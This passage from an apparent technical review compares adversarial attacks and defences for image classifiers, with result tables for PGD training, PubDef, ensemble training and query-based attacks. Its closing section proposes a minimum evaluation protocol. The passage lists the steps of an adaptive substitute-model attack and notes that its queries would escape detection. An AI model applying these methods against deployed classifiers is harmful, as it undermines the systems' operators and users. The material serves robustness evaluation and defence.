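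| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Best in late 2020 without extra training data | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Best in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Average of 98 models | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| Most robust of the 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) produced the most robust model. It modified the best adversarially trained network available, which had scored 73.71%, and needed no further training. Before each activation function, the method replaces any value close to its channel's average with that average. Most values on ordinary images lie in this range and carry little information, so clean accuracy hardly changes, but an attacker can no longer use small shifts there.

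The replacement also makes the gradient zero for those values, so part of the 1.6-point gain could come from weakening the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, although Square Attack provides some check on this. The underlying network's 73.71% does not depend on the modification.

Bunzel finds that the 98 robust models are still less accurate on clean images, by an average of 12.0 points compared with the best ordinary classifier and 7.6 points compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The ten most robust models are on average 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier. None of the 96 models with a matched architecture reached the clean accuracy of its ordinary counterpart, so the claim that MRobust avoids any loss would need strong evidence.

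The record also comes from an unusually large network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for WideResNet-34-10, the size Zhang and colleagues used in 2019. FTA2C, a recent method in its comparison, has 86.36% clean accuracy, 60.44% under FGSM and 49.73% under AutoAttack. White-box accuracy at 8/255 is still only around 50% for networks of this size, and testing with FGSM alone would overstate it by more than ten points.

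## Attackers who have gradients, queries or knowledge of the defence

A classifier that resists adversarial images made using other models can still fail when an attacker uses the classifier's gradient, queries it, or trains a substitute to imitate it. Several defences have done well against transferred images but lost nearly all their accuracy under one of these attacks.

### Good transfer results, no white-box accuracy

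Mądry and colleagues attacked each of their six CIFAR-10 networks both with its own gradient and with transferred images. The transferred images in the table come from a simple network with ordinary training, and all figures are percent accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Transferred PGD | White-box FGSM | White-box FGSM after a random step | White-box PGD, 7 steps | White-box PGD, 20 steps |
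|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary | 6.6 | 27.5 | 19.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Simple, FGSM-trained | 66.3 | 90.9 | 90.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Simple, PGD-trained | 78.1 | 51.7 | 55.9 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Wide, ordinary | 10.9 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Wide, FGSM-trained | 67.6 | 95.1 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wide, PGD-trained | 86.4 | 56.1 | 60.3 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

On transferred images alone, FGSM training seems to give about 80% of the accuracy of PGD training. Under white-box PGD, however, the FGSM-trained networks misclassify every image, which is worse than the networks with no defence.

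Some white-box attacks do not reveal this failure either. The FGSM-trained networks have the highest accuracy in the table under white-box FGSM, and adding a random step before the gradient computation hardly changes that. On an ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues tested, the random step raised the network's error under a one-step attack from 26.6% to 64.8%. It is a useful check for distorted gradients, but only the many-step attack exposed the problem on CIFAR-10.

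Including the random step in training did not make a network robust to PGD when Tramèr and colleagues tested it on MNIST. They trained a convolutional network for 100 epochs on FGSM images that each began with a random step. The network classified more than 90% of such images correctly, but only 18.0% of those made with 20 steps of PGD.

These networks trained on adversarial images made with their own gradients, so their results show only that a network can gain one kind of robustness without gaining another. There are fewer results for networks trained on images made with other models, but they are consistent with this. Tramèr and colleagues report results for Inception v3 on ImageNet under both transferred and white-box attacks, with a budget of 16/256. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

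| Training | Clean images | Worst transferred attack | White-box one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| One-step | 22.0% | 40.8% | 26.6% |
| Ensemble, two frozen sources | 23.6% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Ensemble, three frozen sources | 24.2% | 33.4% | 43.3% |

Adding the third frozen source lowered the error on transferred images by 0.6 points but raised the white-box error by 13.3 points. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the higher white-box error to a drop in the share of adversarial batches made with the network's own gradient, from a third to a quarter. They say both ensemble-trained networks did about as badly against stronger white-box attacks as the network with one-step training.

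PubDef, which never uses the trained network's own input gradient, has the widest gap between its accuracy under transferred attacks and under white-box attacks. It is 88.6% accurate under the worst of 264 transferred attacks, but Sitawarin and colleagues found that white-box PGD with enough steps reduces its accuracy to zero.

A likely reason is that transferred perturbations, at least within two of the groups of source models, seem to occupy only a small part of the permitted space. An attacker with the gradient can use any of the 3,072 directions in a CIFAR-10 image, and training on transferred examples does little to make the network robust in most of them.

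### Black-box security as a goal of its own

Mądry and colleagues briefly discuss Ensemble Adversarial Training and reject it for their purposes. They write that it is not an effective defence in the white-box setting, because PGD can reliably find adversarial examples for networks trained this way.

Tramèr and colleagues agree that white-box security is the stronger property and the one developers should ideally want, but they consider black-box security "a reasonable and more tractable goal for deployed ML models". If an attacker has no access to the weights, a white-box attack matters only to the extent that its images transfer. They add that an attacker may not even be able to send queries when the classifier is part of a larger system, such as a self-driving car.

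Sitawarin and colleagues call the white-box attacker unrealistic. They want developers to use every protection outside the network, such as keeping the weights secret, returning only the predicted class, limiting the number of queries and watching for suspicious ones. The network then has to resist only the attacks that get past these measures. The practical gain is that their defence, PubDef, loses almost no clean accuracy.

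The two sides answer different questions, and the right choice depends largely on whether the weights will stay secret. A company may be able to keep them secret if it runs the classifier on its own servers, but probably not if it installs the classifier on customers' devices. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can extract a model from software they hold, and cite a case involving Google's filter for phishing pages.

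Developers can also end secrecy by choosing to publish their model. In the 2017 competition, Tramèr and colleagues released their network after it won the opening round, which let other teams attack it using its own gradients. Most of the final defences still built on that network. The winning defence, which added a denoiser, had an average score of 95.3%, but some attacks reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. Another team randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the released network, and kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack. The second defence is the better choice for a defender who expects attackers to look for the weakest point, although the competition ranked defences by average score.

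Keeping the weights secret does not help against an attacker who uses a kind of change the defence does not cover. Tramèr and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by 20 degrees before running a many-step attack. Accuracy fell to 65% for both the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues and an ordinary network with pixel rounding, although the rotation alone caused less than 5% error. When they also flipped five random pixels, accuracy fell below 50% for both networks.

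### Attacks through queries

An attacker without the weights may still have a way to send images to the classifier and see its scores. Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef against Square Attack, a random search that keeps changes that reduce the classifier's margin. PubDef's accuracy fell to 55.2% with 100 queries per image and to 8.8% with 1,000. The best public adversarially trained network of the same architecture was still 67.3% accurate after 1,000 queries.

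They then added a little random noise to every incoming image, an existing defence against query attacks. The search compares scores for slightly different images, so noise can hide whether a change helped. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean images and after 1,000 queries, for two noise levels given as standard deviations.

| Network | Clean, no noise | Attacked, no noise | Clean, noise 0.01 | Attacked, noise 0.01 | Clean, noise 0.02 | Attacked, noise 0.02 |
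|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3 | 0.2 | 92.0 | 53.2 | 89.2 | 66.2 |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3 | 67.3 | 85.2 | 76.5 | 85.0 | 78.9 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 8.8 | 92.6 | 75.6 | 88.9 | 79.8 |

With the stronger noise, PubDef is slightly more accurate under attack than the adversarially trained network and almost four points more accurate on clean images. With the weaker noise, it is about a point less accurate after 1,000 queries but has a larger lead on clean images. The combination looks good, though the stronger noise lowers PubDef's clean accuracy, which was its main attraction, by seven points.

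Much of this protection comes from the noise, which in the first row raises an undefended network's accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 66.2%. That is nearly as high as adversarial training achieves without noise. The noise mainly makes it harder for an attacker using this method to tell which changes help, so it does not make the network robust in general.

An attacker who knew about the noise could send each image several times and average the scores. This would take more queries but make the comparison more reliable. Sitawarin and colleagues do not report such a test. Djilani and colleagues describe a related experiment on classifiers that process images before classifying them. Attacks that ignored the processing were about seven times less effective, but attacks designed for it easily overcame the defence.

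### Substitutes that learn from the defence

An attacker can also use queries to make a better source model. *Beware the Black-Box* calls this an adaptive black-box attack. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, describe it as follows:

1. Collect some or all of the images on which the defender trained.
2. Discard their labels, send each image to the defended classifier, and record the class it returns.
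3. Train a substitute network on the images with these new labels.
4. Make adversarial examples on the substitute with its own gradients, and present them to the defended classifier.

The new labels carry information about the defence. If the defended classifier mistakes certain trucks for ships, the substitute learns to make the same mistake. Its decision boundaries should therefore lie closer to the classifier's than those of a network trained on the true labels, and more of the attacks should transfer. Mahmood and colleagues contrast this with a "pure" black-box attack, in which the attacker trains the substitute on the true labels, so the substitute does not depend on the defence.

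This attack could also be hard to detect. Labelling all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes 50,000 queries, as many as Square Attack could use on 50 images with a limit of 1,000 queries each. The attacker can then alter any number of images without further queries. Each labelling query is an ordinary photograph, sent once, so a system that looks for long runs of nearly identical images would not flag them. Adding noise to the queries also hinders this attack less, because it only makes an occasional label wrong.

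The PubDef evaluation excludes attackers who train a proxy on the target's answers, since it assumes that attackers cannot train a network. Vijaykeerthy and colleagues designed their cascade for such attackers, but their CIFAR-10 network still misclassified about 41% of the PGD images made with such a proxy.

### Nine defences under the adaptive attack

Mahmood and colleagues argue that a good white-box result does not prove a defence is robust either. A neural network defence can pass a white-box test because it has made its gradient useless, while attacks that do not use the gradient still succeed. This differs from cryptography, where a system that withstands an attacker who knows more will also withstand one who knows less.

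One study tested nine defences published since 2018 on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale pictures of clothing. The defences used the same underlying network wherever possible and faced the same attackers. The adaptive and pure attackers each ran six gradient attacks on their substitutes. Seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network.

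None of the nine is black-box adversarial training, but some resemble other defences discussed earlier:

- ComDefend and Feature Distillation transform each image before classifying it, as do the denoisers and autoencoders that a defender can place in front of a fixed classifier.
- Ensemble Diversity trains several networks to differ from each other, which is also the idea behind DVERGE and TRS, the ensembles in the PubDef comparison.
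- Buffer Zones uses several networks and can reject an image as adversarial, much as Wang and colleagues reject images for which their two outputs don't match.

The other five have no close counterpart among those defences. They use methods such as random image transformations, error-correcting codes and changes to the network's architecture.

The weak results therefore provide little evidence about training on adversarial examples from other sources. They give more reason to worry about how defences are tested, because most of these defences had been published at leading conferences.

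Mahmood and colleagues also varied the attacker's share of the training data, testing 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 1%, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10. A substitute trained on so few images would probably be inaccurate, and Wu and colleagues found that attacks from an inaccurate source transfer poorly. A defence may therefore withstand the 500-image attacker because the substitute is poor, so its developer should also report the result for an attacker with all the data.

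### Current black-box attacks against adversarial training

Adversarial training with gradients has done much better against black-box attackers. Djilani and colleagues tested it on 5,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 4/255. They first compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one under 13 attacks. Nine were transfer attacks, two used only queries, and two (BASES and TREMBA) combined queries with source models. They then extended the test to nine defended models. Swin-L, a large transformer, was among the strongest.

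The table shows how often some of the attacks changed the prediction. AutoAttack, which has full access to the model, is included for comparison.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Defended Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV (transfer) | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| BASES (transfer and queries) | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| TREMBA (transfer and queries) | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
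| Square Attack (queries) | 79.0% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack (white-box) | – | 43.8% | 26.0% |

At this budget, standard adversarial training stops most of the attacks that work on an ordinary network. Square Attack is the most successful black-box attack on both defended models, perhaps because it doesn't depend on a source model. But it succeeds only about a third as often as AutoAttack, so testing with black-box attacks alone would make either model look much more robust than it is.

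More computation helped the attackers only a little. Running the transfer attacks for five times as many steps raised their success rate against the defended ResNet-50 by at most 3.1 points. Doubling the number of queries raised TREMBA's success rate from 32.7% to 37.8%, though that test seems to have used a larger budget.

The paper is less clear about large perturbation budgets. It reports in one passage that Square Attack reached 79% at 16/255, apparently against the defended network, but in another that only TREMBA exceeded 30%. The main finding is therefore most reliable at 4/255.

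Models that were more robust to white-box attacks were generally more robust to black-box attacks too, with one notable exception. The defended model that ranked second against AutoAttack, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, did worse against several transfer attacks than older models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that its ordinary network shares weaknesses with the ordinary networks that the attackers used to make their images.

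Attackers did better against robust models when they used robust sources. With ordinary sources, BASES succeeded against Swin-L on 1.3% of images. When the sources included robust networks, this rose to 12.6%. One of those networks was Swin-B, a smaller model from the same developers with the same kind of defence. A single robust source of a different design produced the rise from 0.5% to 8.2% described earlier, so the source need not be so similar to the target. Djilani and colleagues also measured gradients on 1,000 images and found that robust models' gradients are more similar to each other than to those of ordinary models, even across very different architectures.

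BlackboxBench, a 2025 benchmark, covers 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with both ordinary and adversarially trained models. Its results also show that attacks transfer better between models with compatible training.

According to Djilani and colleagues' description of the main defence types, all nine defended models in their study either used gradient-based adversarial training or included a network that did.

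A developer who trains without gradients should compare the result with a gradient-trained network of the same architecture, since that network already resists most black-box attacks.

### The least that an evaluation should include

A classifier trained on black-box examples needs at least four tests, all at the budget used in training, because each can reveal a failure the others might miss.

The first is a white-box attack, either PGD with many steps and several random starts or AutoAttack. It shows whether the network is robust or has only learned to resist the images that its training method could generate. A network that fails this test may still be useful, as PubDef is, but only while its weights stay secret. If the classifier contains a part that blocks gradients, PGD can fail for that reason alone, so the tester has to replace that part with a differentiable approximation.

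The second is a query attack that the developer did not use in training. It exposes networks whose gradients mislead white-box attacks, and networks that are robust only to the changes one particular search makes. For MRobust, whose published tests all use its own training attack, the Square Attack component of AutoAttack would be suitable. A network trained on Square Attack images would need to be tested with a different search. If any query or transfer attack lowers accuracy more than the white-box attack does, the white-box result overstates the network's robustness.

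The third is a transfer attack from sources with the same defence. The developer trains a second copy of the network from different random weights, makes adversarial examples on it, and tries them on the first. This tests the defence against an attacker who knows the method but not the weights. The wide FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 67.6% accuracy on adversarial images from an ordinary source but 0% on those from its second copy. It is also useful to attack from a substitute trained on the defended classifier's outputs, which represents an attacker who can query the classifier but doesn't know the method.

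The fourth is accuracy on clean images, which shows how much accuracy the defence loses when there is no attack, and how much of one model's lead over another under attack was already there without it. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same class. On CIFAR-10, such a network would be right 10% of the time, but no attack could change its prediction, so every attack on it would have a success rate of zero by the measure that Djilani and colleagues use.
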